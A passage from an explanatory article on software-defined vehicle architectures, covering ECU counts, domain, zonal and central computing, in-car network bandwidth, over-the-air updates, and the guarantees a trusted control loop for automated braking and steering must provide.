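# Software-Defined Vehicle Architecture and Trusted Control Loops for Automated Driving

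## How a car's computers are arranged and what "software-defined" means

A software-defined vehicle is a car whose functions depend mainly on software that its maker can change over the car's life without changing the hardware. For decades, carmakers added a function such as anti-lock braking or electric seats by adding a small computer that did only that job, and they often bought the computer and its software together from one supplier. Many carmakers are now moving those functions onto a few powerful computers so that they can send new software to cars they have already sold and let driving software use data from the whole car. This is difficult because some of the software controls steering and braking.

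Engineers call the arrangement of a car's computers, networks, sensors, actuators and power supply its electrical/electronic architecture, or E/E architecture.

### One brake request, from foot or camera to wheel

When a driver presses the pedal of a car with conventional hydraulic brakes, fluid carries the force to the wheels and squeezes the brake pads against the discs. Electronics intervene when a wheel is about to lock. Sensors, devices that turn a physical quantity into an electrical signal, measure the speed of each wheel and send it to an electronic control unit (ECU), a small embedded computer that traditionally serves one function. Packt's *Introducing the Vehicle Electrical/Electronic Architecture* gives the example of the braking control module, an ECU that runs anti-lock braking and stability control, which brakes single wheels to correct a skid. If one wheel slows far more sharply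 than the car could, the ECU signals the brake modulator, a block of valves and a pump, to lower the pressure at that wheel and then raise it again. The modulator is an actuator, a device that turns an electrical signal into physical action. The wheel picks up speed, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

A car's braking system can take requests from other parts of the vehicle as well as from the driver, as described in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. A familiar example is automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires on light vehicles. When sensors detect an imminent crash, the system applies the brakes if the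 driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. An ECU, often in the same housing as the camera behind the windscreen, recognises a person in the camera's images and calculates that the car will hit them unless it slows. It then sends a message requesting a specific deceleration over a bus, a shared cable on which any connected ECU can send and all the others receive. The most common type is the Controller Area Network, or CAN. A standard CAN message holds an identifier and at most eight bytes of data, which is enough for a deceleration value, a counter to detect missing messages and a checksum to detect corrupted ones. If the camera and the brakes are on different buses, the message passes through a gateway, a computer that forwards selected messages between networks. The brake ECU checks the request and converts it into a pressure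 for each wheel, and the modulator's pump builds that pressure without the driver pressing the pedal.

Software on a computer near the camera determines that the car should slow down, and software on a second computer, near the brakes, determines how hard each wheel can brake without locking. Much of the debate over newer designs is about which of these jobs can move to a different computer.

### Four arrangements

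Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou (2026), in *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*, distinguish four arrangements, which arrived roughly in this order.

| Arrangement | Where computation happens | What the wiring follows |
|---|---|---|
| One ECU per function | In many small ECUs, each close to the devices it controls | Function: each ECU has wires to its own sensors and actuators |
| Domain controllers | In one stronger computer for each group of related functions, with smaller ECUs beneath it | Function still, now grouped into one network per domain |
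| Zonal controllers | Partly in the zonal controllers, partly in computers elsewhere; designs differ | Position: each device connects to the nearest zonal controller |
| Central computer | In one or a few high-performance computers | Usually position, with zonal controllers linked to the centre by a fast backbone |

The first arrangement grew gradually until some cars had more than 100 ECUs (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*). It is mature and modular, but it makes the wiring heavy and later changes awkward.

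A domain controller is one computer that handles a group of related functions. Typical domains are the powertrain, the body (doors, lights, seats), infotainment and driver assistance. In the pedestrian example, a driver-assistance controller would now merge the camera and radar data before sending a brake request to the brake ECU. The smaller ECUs mostly stay where they were, and data for a function that needs two domains still has to cross between their networks.

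A zonal controller serves the devices in one region of the car, whatever their function. The one at the front left might connect a headlamp, a door lock, a parking sensor and a wheel-speed sensor. It supplies them with power, collects their signals and sends these over an Ethernet backbone that runs at gigabits per second. Wires are shorter because each device only has to reach the nearest controller.

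This layout works well with a central computer. Mauser and colleagues describe the principle as separating computing from input and output. Most of the logic runs in a few powerful machines, and the zonal controllers mainly pass data and commands between those machines and the physical devices. In such a car, the software that recognises the pedestrian runs centrally, and its brake request may go out through a zonal controller.

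"Zonal" describes where a car's wires go and "central" describes where its computing happens, so the two are not successive stages of development. *The next step in E/E architectures*, a white paper from Bosch, one of the largest parts suppliers, lists only three arrangements and treats zonal controllers as a feature of the centralised one. It also reports that in some designs a zonal controller is little more than an extension of the central computer, while in others it runs the doors, lights and seats of its region largely by itself. A car with zonal wiring may therefore have very little of its software centralised.

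### Why real cars mix them

Few production cars match a single row of the table, and brakes show why. Bosch has seen no major step towards separating fast control loops from the sensors and actuators they serve. The savings would be small, the safety requirements are very strict, and existing brake and steering units are already highly optimised for cost and performance. Becker and colleagues derived 198 functional safety requirements for one generic hydraulic brake system. Bosch sells brake and steering units and so has an interest in keeping them in use, but there is also an independent engineering reason. An anti-lock controller has to correct wheel pressure very quickly, and sending signals across the car's network would add delay and more parts that can fail. Bosch's own diagram of an early centralised car shows separate ECUs for stability control and power steering, as well as several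 "central" computers, including one each for the cockpit, driver assistance and vehicle motion.

Cameras are also hard to connect by zone, in their case because they produce so much data. A two-megapixel camera recording 12 bits per pixel and 30 images per second produces 720 megabits per second. Conventional in-vehicle networks such as CAN carry several megabits per second, according to the consultancy PwC. Bosch expects cameras and lidar (laser-based distance sensors) to keep direct links to the driver-assistance computer at first, even in cars whose slower sensors connect by zone.

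Zonal controllers pay for themselves when they replace other ECUs and a lot of cable. A cheap car with few features has less of both to replace, and Bosch doubts that adding zonal controllers to such a car is always worth the cost.

A carmaker's history also affects its choice of architecture. PwC points out that established carmakers sell petrol, hybrid and electric models, have separate teams for different ECUs, and must keep that business profitable while they fund its replacement. Newer electric-car companies could start with domain or zonal designs because they had no older systems to migrate, though they have less experience of building cars that stay reliable for many years.

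### Definitions that disagree

The term "software-defined" has no agreed definition, and it usually does not refer to a particular arrangement of hardware. Computer Weekly's *IDTechEx significant confusion surrounds SDV core meaning* reports that the research firm IDTechEx found widespread confusion about the term even after years of heavy use.

The Japanese government has one of the broadest definitions of a software-defined vehicle. *Mobility Digital Transformation (DX) Strategy Formulated* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), defines it as a vehicle that offers new value, such as more advanced driving functions, through continuous updates from the cloud. The definition doesn't include a computer layout or a minimum share of the car that updates must reach.

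S&P Global Mobility (2025), an automotive data company, uses a much stricter definition. It defines a software-defined vehicle as one that can receive both updates and upgrades over the air "across all domains" for its whole life. Separating hardware from software makes this possible. The company rates cars on a readiness scale from 0 to 5, using 35 technical parameters. Zonal architecture first appears at Level 3, so the layout of the computers affects the score even though the definition does not mention it.

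Liotou and colleagues write that central computing and over-the-air updates are best understood as foundations of the software-defined vehicle, not as its definition. Yet the definition they propose includes "centralized controls" and requires every software component to support over-the-air updates. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if centralisation is only a means, a car that achieved the same result with well-designed domain controllers ought to qualify as software-defined.

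So the definitions differ on how much of the car must be changeable and whether the term implies a certain architecture. PwC defines the software-defined vehicle as the whole ecosystem of car, cloud and services, with the user's experience at its core. That may help a company plan its business, but it makes it difficult to say whether any given car is software-defined.

The vehicle-based definitions all require software that sets the car's functions and can change after sale. It seems best to use only those requirements and treat the central computer as one way to meet them. Otherwise, the claim that centralised designs make software easier to change becomes true by definition, and nobody can test it.

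### Connected, updatable, electric, self-driving

Several terms overlap with "software-defined". *The levels of software-defined vehicles* (2025), a chart from the automotive software company Elektrobit, separates some of them. A connected car exchanges data with the outside world, for live traffic information or a phone app, but its own software may never change. An updatable car can receive security patches or new maps over the air, but its functions stay the same. An upgradeable car can gain functions it did not have when it left the factory, and "software-defined" begins to fit only at this level.

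A software-defined car does not have to be electric. In its *Mobility Digital Transformation (DX) Strategy* (2024), METI expects software-defined cars with every kind of powertrain, including combustion engines. Carmakers often introduce electric drive and software-defined architecture together because a new electric platform is a chance to redesign the electronics.

"Software-defined" also doesn't mean self-driving. Elektrobit puts adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, at its Level 0, where the software never changes. A car can therefore automate part of the driving with fixed software. It could also gain new functions every few months and still leave all the steering to its driver.

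A car is harder to classify if it receives new navigation and music apps over the air but its brake software never changes. METI's strategy counts cars with over-the-air updates "for infotainment only" as a form of software-defined vehicle. PwC puts such a car at Level 2 on its scale and uses the term "software-defined" only from Level 3. The car fails S&P Global Mobility's test because the updates do not reach all domains. Elektrobit allows a single domain to be rated separately, so a car might be at Level 4 for its cockpit and much lower elsewhere.

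Elektrobit's approach fits this car best. The cockpit is software-defined but the car as a whole is not, because the maker cannot remotely update the functions that make it move and stop once it is sold. Update frequency is a poor guide to whether a car is software-defined. Bosch expects the software for ordinary driving to be mature when production starts and to change less often than the rest, for reasons of safety and regulation. Brake software that the maker can update remotely but seldom does is still different from software that can only be changed in a workshop.

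The choice of definition also affects the statistics. METI assumed worldwide sales of 35 to 41 million software-defined vehicles in 2030 and aimed for Japanese companies to supply 30% of them. These figures mean little unless the reader knows whether an updatable music player is enough for a car to be counted.

### Who must respond when something fails

The vocabulary for driving automation is more settled. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly by the engineering association SAE International and the standards body ISO, defines levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver support, often called driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. A level describes the feature in use, so one car may offer Level 2 on most roads and Level 3 in motorway traffic jams. The levels do not cover emergency braking or stability control,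 because these systems intervene only briefly instead of taking over part of the driving for a sustained period.

The practical difference between Levels 2, 3 and 4 becomes clear when a part breaks. Suppose a radar sensor fails on a motorway.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. The system may switch itself off, and the driver then has to take over at once.

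At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise it. After the radar fault, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps at a lower speed, while the person prepares to take control. The person must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a broken suspension part. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot do so in every situation that requires it.

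At Level 4 no human needs to respond. The system itself must bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In one of the document's examples, a driverless car in a city centre has a failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and calls for help. Level 5, unlike Level 4, is not restricted to particular roads or conditions.

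These levels describe the role that the designers gave to each party, not how well anyone performs it. A person who reads a book while a Level 2 feature is active still has the driver's role. A Level 4 label does not prove that the car will always stop safely, because that requires evidence about the particular system.

The automation level also affects what hardware a car needs. If no person is there to take over, the car needs a backup for whatever fails. SAE International gives the example of a backup power source. Bosch finds that moving from driver assistance to Level 3 or above already requires considerably more sensors, computing power and redundancy. Carmakers can add software after the sale, but it is expensive to install this equipment in every car in case its owner later wants the feature. Bosch therefore suggests that carmakers build separate variants of non-premium cars, one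 that can accept Level 3 functions later and one that cannot.

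## Why one computer per function limits intelligence and updates

There are four arguments against giving every function its own ECU. Small processors cannot run the large models that automated driving needs. Older networks cannot carry raw sensor data to the computer that interprets it. Carmakers cannot freely change software that a supplier wrote for one chip and still owns. Most features depend on several ECUs, so a small change can require several companies to release new software together and test it on many versions of the car.

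These claims are largely independent. A car could have a very fast driving computer and still be hard to update, or receive new seat and lighting functions every month without being able to recognise a pedestrian.

### How many ECUs and how much code

Counts of ECUs per car are fairly consistent. *Engineering Automotive Software* (Broy, Krüger and colleagues, 2007), which had a BMW employee among its four authors, gives about 70 for a premium car, with some 270 functions that a user interacts with. In 2019, Volkswagen gave a figure of up to 70 for cars of its main brand, as Just Auto reported. *Ford Admits Its Current EVs Aren’t Software Defined* (Hurd, 2026) gives more than 70 for the F-150 Lightning, Ford's electric pickup. For 2015, *Foundations of Automotive Software* (Arthur, Becker and colleagues, 2022), a study for NHTSA, uses Volvo's estimate of about 100. Most of these numbers come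 from carmakers, who are in a position to know, though they may differ on whether to count very small modules, such as one in a door.

Forecasts have been less accurate. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) repeated a prediction that cars would have 300 ECUs by 2020, far more than any of the counts above.

Figures for code size are much less reliable. The consultancy McKinsey wrote that some vehicles had about 10 million lines of code in 2010 and roughly 150 million by 2016. Arthur and colleagues give about 100 million for 2015 and label it a rough order of magnitude. Synopsys' *New Cars Will Contain 600 Million Lines of Code by 2027* says that modern vehicles took half a century to reach 300 million lines and predicts that the number will double within twelve months. Synopsys sells tools to chip and software developers, so its prediction deserves little weight.

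Even counts for single units vary widely. Arthur and colleagues list 50,000 lines of code for a powertrain controller and about 14 million for a steer-by-wire system, the latter taken from a supplier's press release. These figures almost certainly do not count the same kind of thing. They also find that infotainment, navigation and comfort features account for most of the growth in code, so a large total is a poor measure of how hard it is to change the brakes.

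The reported average product-development cycle for a whole vehicle is 6.7 years. One new powertrain controller took about 24 months to reach the market and 40 person-years of work, with five months of validation. The controller figures come from undated lecture slides and describe a single example. They give a sense of the scale of the work but don't measure how long a software change takes.

### What a small processor can run

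Most traditional ECUs use a microcontroller, a single chip that holds a processor, memory and connections for sensors and actuators. It runs its program directly from flash memory on the same chip, which Packt calls a key requirement for ECUs with hard real-time limits, where a late answer counts as a failure. The processor can fetch each instruction in a predictable time, so engineers can work out the longest a task will take.

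However, such memory is small. The powertrain controller in Arthur and colleagues' example had 256 Kb, presumably kilobytes. One raw image from the two-megapixel camera described earlier needs 3 megabytes, nearly twelve times as much. The neural networks that usually recognise objects in images also need memory for their weights, the numbers they learned from examples. A network with a million weights needs about a megabyte even at one byte per weight, and many perception networks are far larger.

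Mauser and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of car software and named driver assistance and automated driving among the three areas that most drive change, because computer vision pushes microcontrollers to their limits. Prototypes of centralised cars run on very different machines. In *AUTOFRAME*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2025) ran lane detection, motion planning and vehicle control on a desktop-class computer with 16 processor cores and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The simulated car had one colour camera and one depth camera, and it drove on a single-lane test track. The experiment tested a way to organise software, so it does not show the minimum computing power these tasks need.

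The claim about small processors is true, but it proves less than its supporters often suggest, because a dedicated ECU does not have to be small. A carmaker can add one powerful driving computer and leave the other seventy ECUs alone, which is roughly what a domain controller for driver assistance does. Arthur and colleagues expect automated driving to bring graphics processors and faster networks into cars, but that is no reason to move the seat controls onto the same computer.

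There are also good reasons to keep some functions on their own computers. A brake ECU has its own processor and memory, so it keeps working if the entertainment system crashes. Its timing is well understood because few other programs share the processor. Kirchner and colleagues, who favour centralisation, acknowledge that a failure in a central platform could have widespread effects. Software can keep programs apart on a shared computer, but engineers then have to prove that the separation works.

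Separate ECUs are good at stopping a crashed program from taking down its neighbours, but they offer much less protection against wrong data. If a camera ECU sends a believable but mistaken request for hard braking, the message's counter and checksum will be correct, and the brake ECU may well apply the brakes.

### What a bus can carry

CAN often runs at 0.5 megabits per second and can reach 1. A newer version, CAN FD, raises the rate to 8 megabits per second and allows up to 64 bytes of data in a message instead of eight, according to *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025). Simple devices such as window motors may use LIN, a cheaper bus that carries 20 kilobits per second, according to *An Overview of Attacks and Defences on Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2019). The table shows how long each bus would need to send one raw 24-megabit image, ignoring the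 extra data that every message carries.

| Network | Data rate | Time for one raw image |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.02 Mbit/s | 20 minutes |
| CAN | 0.5 Mbit/s | 48 seconds |
| CAN FD | 8 Mbit/s | 3 seconds |
| Automotive Ethernet | 1,000 Mbit/s | 0.024 seconds |

The camera produces a new image every 0.033 seconds, so only Ethernet is fast enough, and this one camera uses 72% of the link. Several cameras together need links of multiple gigabits per second, which *An Architecture for In-Vehicle Network* (2020) described as only recently available for cars. *Simulation of Mixed Critical In-vehicular Networks* (2018) calculates that even a compressed, low-resolution stream of 7 megabits per second is 14 times what a 0.5-megabit-per-second CAN bus can carry. CAN FD could barely carry this stream, with almost no capacity left for other messages.

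Cars with older networks avoid the problem by having the ECU beside the camera analyse the images and send only the result, as in the earlier emergency-braking example.

This arrangement can miss objects that each sensor detects only faintly. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit road, and the camera records a faint patch and the radar a weak echo. Two ECUs working separately might each discard their own signal as noise, while a computer with both sets of raw data could detect that the signals come from the same spot. The old networks lack the capacity for this technique, known as raw sensor fusion. *Simulation of Mixed Critical In-vehicular Networks* puts the capacity needed to fuse raw laser-scanner and camera data at more than ten times that of the in-car networks of its day.

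Bandwidth therefore limits where a car can interpret its surroundings, but carmakers do not have to replace every bus. A brake request still fits on CAN, whichever computer sends it. Bosch expects cameras to keep direct cables to the driver-assistance computer, which is one way around the bandwidth limit. *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes another, in which older buses connect the devices inside each zone and Ethernet connects the zones.

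A network can also be both fast and predictable in its timing. *An Architecture for In-Vehicle Network* calculates worst-case delays to show that a network fast enough for cameras can also carry slow signals within guaranteed time limits. The simplified analysis assumes that each data flow is small compared with the link's capacity.

### Who can change the software

Broy and colleagues trace the dependence of software on its chip to the pressure to save money on hardware. If a company builds 500,000 cars a year for seven years, saving one euro on each of 20 components per car saves €70 million. This gives it a strong reason to buy the smallest chip that will do the job. Programmers then have to squeeze their code into that chip, which makes the code hard to extend, hard to repair and almost impossible to move to another processor.

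Software has to move to new processors sooner or later, because a car model stays in production for seven or eight years while its processors have a life cycle of less than five. Broy and colleagues estimated that functionality usually changes by no more than 10% between car generations, yet carmakers and suppliers rewrite much more than that of the software.

They argued that reusing half of the software would save up to €100 million per generation, more than the €70 million saved by using cheap chips. But they put electrical development at €300 million or more and software at one to two thirds of that, so half the software is worth between €50 million and €100 million. At the lower end, cheap chips would save more. The case for more capable hardware was strongest for optional equipment that few customers buy, because its development cost per car is high.

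Since 2007, programs have become much easier to move if they use AUTOSAR, a set of software standards from a partnership of carmakers and suppliers. *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development* (2021) explains that AUTOSAR gives programs a common interface for exchanging data, whether they run on the same ECU or on different ones. A program's new chip still needs enough memory and has to finish the task on time.

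Even with a common interface, a carmaker may lack the right to change a supplier's program. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has said that 150 companies write the software in Ford's cars and that he has to ask Bosch for permission to change the code that controls the seats. The Drive quotes him as saying that this code would still be Bosch's intellectual property even if Ford had a fast modem and could rewrite it. Ford chose this arrangement. According to Green Car Reports, the company saved about $500 per vehicle by making suppliers bid against each other for each module.

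Christian Senger, then Volkswagen's board member for digital cars, said that the company also bought "hardware and software in a package" and dealt with up to 70 ECU suppliers and another 200 software partners, CarBuzz reported. Volkswagen Group said it developed 10% of its cars' software itself and aimed to raise that to at least 60% by 2025.

All this is good evidence that carmakers often cannot change their own cars without help, but weaker evidence against giving each function its own computer. A carmaker could keep 70 ECUs and buy the source code for each, with the right to modify it, although it would pay more and need people who understood the code. A carmaker that buys a central computer full of closed software still depends on suppliers, but on fewer of them.

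In *5 Ways Automakers Lose Control of Software*, Sherwood (2026) warns that carmakers can lose the ability to patch and maintain a car during its life. The warning draws on work with the first generation of software-defined vehicles. Sherwood chairs a consultancy that sells open-source software services, so the proposed solution warrants caution, but the description of the problem fits what Ford and Volkswagen have said about themselves.

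TechCentral suggested that Volkswagen's biggest hurdle might be its culture, with seven-year product cycles and managers who had almost total control over what went into their own models. New wiring would not change that culture, but the layout of a car's electronics and the contracts for buying them do influence each other. When every function comes with its own computer, a purchasing department can easily request bids for each computer, and buying the software separately starts to look like an unnecessary expense.

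### Why a small change involves so many units

Central locking used to only lock the doors. In the cars that Broy and colleagues describe, it also adjusts the seats, mirrors and radio to suit the key's owner, locks the doors above a certain speed, unlocks them after a crash and flashes the lights. Different teams and suppliers developed the subsystems that do these jobs.

*Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang and Fuhrmann, 2017) measured how common such connections are in the driving-dynamics and driver-assistance functions of a future BMW sport utility vehicle. Using the design database for these functions, it counted a dependency whenever part of one feature sent data to part of another. It found 1,451 dependencies among 94 features. Only nine features had none, and one influenced 53 others.

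They then showed 100 of these dependencies to four BMW experts, each responsible for the area concerned. The experts had not known about 58 of them. They could find no good explanation for ten of those 58, which may have been errors in the analysis or the database, so the safer figure is 48 that were plausible and previously unknown to the experts. This is a small sample from one company, but it shows that even specialists may not know which features a change will affect.

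The 1,451 dependencies are in the logical design, before its parts are assigned to particular ECUs, so they would exist even if all 94 features ran on one computer. Centralisation can reduce the number of companies and separate software packages involved in a change, but the features still affect one another.

#### A worked example: blending two kinds of braking

An electric car has both friction brakes and regenerative braking, in which the motor acts as a generator that slows the wheels and charges the battery. Software splits each braking request between the two.

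If the driver of a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) requests a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 4,000 newtons of braking force. With regenerative braking limited by software to 40 kilowatts, the motor supplies 2,000 newtons at this speed and the friction brakes supply the other 2,000. If the carmaker raises the limit to 60 kilowatts to recover more energy, the motor supplies 3,000 newtons and the friction brakes only 1,000.

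In a car with one electronic control unit (ECU) per function, a change that sounds like editing one number could involve several ECUs. The exact division of work differs between cars.

| Unit | Role in the change | Likely supplier | What engineers test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake ECU | Splits the force and prevents wheels from locking | Brake specialist | Stopping distance, pedal feel, braking on ice |
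| Drive control unit | Makes the motor deliver its share | Powertrain specialist | Accuracy and delay of motor braking, overheating |
| Battery management unit | Reports how much power the battery can accept | Battery maker or carmaker | Cold, full and ageing batteries |
| Gateway | Passes messages between networks | Electronics supplier | Late and missing messages |
| Driver-assistance ECU | Requests braking without the driver | Camera or radar supplier | Cruise control and emergency braking |
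| Body controller | Switches the brake lamps | Body-electronics supplier | Lamps when the motor alone slows the car |
| Instrument display | Shows recovered energy | Display supplier | Displayed values |

Vitesco Technologies was the only supplier of the drive control unit for Volkswagen's electric-car platform, according to Continental's *Vitesco Technologies Supplies the Drive Control Unit for the Volkswagen ID.3* (2020). For that unit at least, Volkswagen had to deal with only one supplier.

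Perhaps only the brake, drive and battery units need new code, but the others need tests because their behaviour depends on those three. Suppose the battery is nearly full and suddenly limits charging to 20 kilowatts, so the motor can supply only 1,000 newtons of braking force. Until the brake ECU receives the message and builds up pressure, the car is 2,000 newtons short, half of what the driver asked for. Under the old limit, the gap would have been 1,000 newtons. Because the change doubles the braking force lost when a message is late, engineers have to test message delays again even if the gateway hasn't changed.

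Mismatched software versions are another problem. If three units can each run old or new software, there are eight possible combinations, but the designers intended only two of them, all old and all new. An interrupted update or a replacement part from a warehouse can produce one of the other six. The carmaker must either make those combinations safe or prevent the car from driving with them.

Hardware variants add to the difficulty. Two motors, three batteries and two sizes of brake make twelve versions of the car. Broy and colleagues calculated that 80 optional items allow up to 2 to the power of 80 configurations, but that number exaggerates the difficulty, since a better radio has no effect on braking. Arthur and colleagues give a more realistic figure of about 10,000 variants for one family of Ford cars, based on combinations of ECU components. Engineers still have to decide which of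 those variants affect the change they are making, and the BMW interviews suggest that they can get this wrong.

If a central computer split the braking force instead, one team could write the new rule, and the brake and drive units would carry out the computer's commands. The carmaker would have fewer suppliers to coordinate and fewer mixed versions to manage. Hurd reports that a Ford engineer working on the company's next electric platform calls the staff who hold the present system together "people putty" and says the new team does not need them. The engineer has an obvious interest in the new design, but the saving is plausible.

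The tests on ice and with a cold battery would still be needed, and a team that relies on a frozen lake may have to wait for winter. In *Aspects of complexity in automotive software systems* (2025), developers at the truck maker Scania linked the effort of maintaining software to managing variants and to complicated hardware-control tasks, both of which remain with a central computer.

### Updating dedicated ECUs over the air

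A car with a modem and a suitable gateway can send new software to any ECU designed to accept it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that software on a traditional ECU is hard to change except by hand, through a cable. For example, Continental advertised the ID.3's drive control unit, a dedicated unit from an outside supplier, as allowing software updates "at any time".

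Writing new software into an ECU's memory, known as flashing, takes longer for larger programs. At 0.5 megabits per second, a 256-kilobyte program takes about four seconds to transfer, plus time to erase the old version and check the new one. All the software in Broy and colleagues' premium car, about 100 megabytes, would take at least 27 minutes over a single CAN bus at that rate. The gigabyte they forecast for the next generation would take almost four and a half hours. The brake controller is quick to flash, but the entertainment system needs a faster connection because of its maps and graphics.

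Coordinating the updates is harder than transferring them. Nitsche, Uven and colleagues, who lead a European research project on updates, point out in *Multi-Partner Project* that changing a function spread over several components requires a record of which versions depend on which, a way to update the components together and a check that the result is consistent. Without these, the update can create safety problems. They list these difficulties for software-defined vehicles, where programs may run on several computers in the car and in the cloud. Dedicated ECUs add to the number of parts that must be compatible, but they are not the only cause of the difficulty.

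### Automated driving and convenience features

The limits on computing power and bandwidth matter for automated driving that combines raw data from several sensors. They hardly matter for convenience features such as seats and door locks, which need little computing and whose commands fit easily on a slow bus. Even for automated driving, the limits justify only a powerful computer with fast links to its sensors, so the brake ECU can stay beside the brakes.

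Supplier ownership and joint releases affect both the software that moves seats, lights and mirrors and the software for braking and steering. A carmaker has more to gain from removing them in the first group, where agreeing on a change may take longer than testing it. A new braking or steering function still has to pass the same physical tests once all the suppliers have agreed. Slow flashing is mainly a problem for entertainment systems on old data buses.

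A carmaker could improve automated driving while keeping most of its older ECUs. To change how the doors, seats and lights work together after sale, it would first need the right to edit their software, which it could get through either a new contract or a new computer.

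## What a trusted control loop must guarantee

No standard defines the term "trusted control loop", but here it means the path from sensing through decision to actuation and back, with evidence that the path stays safe within stated limits even when parts fail. Those limits might be motorways in dry weather below 130 km/h. The path is a loop because the sensors measure the effect of each command, and the next decision starts from that measurement. A fast computer with direct links to its sensors can run automated-driving software, but a carmaker needs a trusted control loop before it lets that software steer and brake.

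It seems more useful to define a trusted control loop by what it must guarantee than by its structure, because a brake ECU beside the wheels and a central computer can then both belong to the same loop. The loop needs valid and fresh inputs, a bounded delay, commands within a safe envelope, clear authority over the actuators, a defined response to faults, protection from tampering, and evidence for all of these. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents a related structural concept, dividing the driving computer into a channel that normally drives and a simpler one that can take over.

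### How each requirement can fail alone

If the software that reads a camera hangps and keeps passing on the same image, every later stage may still work correctly and on time, but with a two-second-old image of a street that may no longer be empty. Other programs can detect this fault if each image carries a sequence number and the sender regularly signals that it is still running. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, build both measures into a method for sharing sensor data between programs, along with an optional checksum to detect corruption. The camera itself should assign the number, since a faulty program could give an old image a new number. These checks would not detect a camera that a car wash has knocked out of alignment, because its images are fresh and intact even though they place a pedestrian a metre from their true position.

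A loop can also fail by reaching the right answer too late. For example, a correct brake command may be useless if it is delayed by half a second. Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* that processing time can grow with the number of objects and lanes. A crowded crossing, which has more people to track than an empty road, could therefore cause such a delay.

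A timely command based on good data can still be dangerous. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, travelling at 18 km/h with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, simple geometry gives a sideways acceleration of about 0.8 metres per second squared. At 120 km/h, the same angle would require about 35 metres per second squared, more than three times the acceleration of gravity, and the tyres would slide long before that. Kirchner and colleagues' framework can verify that a steering command stays below a maximum angle. But a single fixed maximum is either too tight for parking or too loose for a motorway, so the safe limits have to change with speed. They also have to change with traffic, because even a gentle lane change is dangerous when another car is alongside. A separate checker can enforce such limits.

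Two plans that are each safe may be unsafe when combined. If an obstacle is in the middle of the lane, one program might plan to pass it on the left and another on the right. If the steering unit averages their requests, the car drives into the obstacle. Saito and colleagues recorded a real disagreement in a test car, where one planner continued straight ahead while another slowed down and turned right. The car normally follows the second planner, a neural network that turns sensor data into a path more directly than the conventional planner does. A final program switches to the conventional planner if the network's path departs from the route or breaks traffic rules. This may not be the best rule, but it ensures that a single program decides which plan the car follows.

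A car can detect a fault immediately and still respond badly. If its only response is to stop where it is, that is adequate on a quiet street, but Törngren and colleagues point out that it could be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. Designers have to decide what the car does after each kind of fault, how long it may take, and which parts must keep working in the meantime. Keeping those parts working usually requires some redundancy.

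An attacker with access to the car's network could request moderate braking on an empty motorway. The message would have the right format, a fresh counter and a correct checksum, because anyone can calculate a checksum. It would also carry the identifier of the camera ECU, which is allowed to request braking. To detect the forgery, the brake ECU would need a cryptographic code that only the real sender can produce.

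A car can drive well even when evidence of its safety is missing. If a carmaker moves its driving software to a new processor and ships it without measuring the timing again, the car may be as safe as before, or safer, but nobody knows. Saito and colleagues say that their latency figures depend on the chips they used and that a different layout would need new figures.

### Four standards, divided by the cause of the danger

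No single standard covers all of this, so engineers use several, which differ mainly in the cause of the danger they address. The table shows four reasons a car might fail to brake for a pedestrian.

| Standard | Subject | Possible cause of the missed braking |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A short circuit in the camera ECU stops the brake request |
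| ISO 21448 | Unsafe behaviour without a malfunction | Everything works as designed, but low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Someone floods the network with messages and delays the request |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Elements that use artificial intelligence (AI) | The training images showed almost no wheelchair users, and the neural network misses one |

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, such as bugs. It excludes a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well the system works when nothing is broken. The 2018 edition is still the published one, but on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as managing changes and establishing confidence in software tools.

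ISO 21448 covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), where the danger comes from "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022). The specification may be inadequate, for example because it omits people pushing bicycles across a motorway, or the sensors and software may not perform well enough. The first edition, from June 2022, still applies. ISO plans to replace it with a second edition, which it listed as a working draft in July 2026.

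A slow brake command could fall under either standard. If a bug makes the software miss its deadline, that is a malfunction. If the software meets its deadline but the designers allowed too much time, the specification is at fault and ISO 21448 applies.

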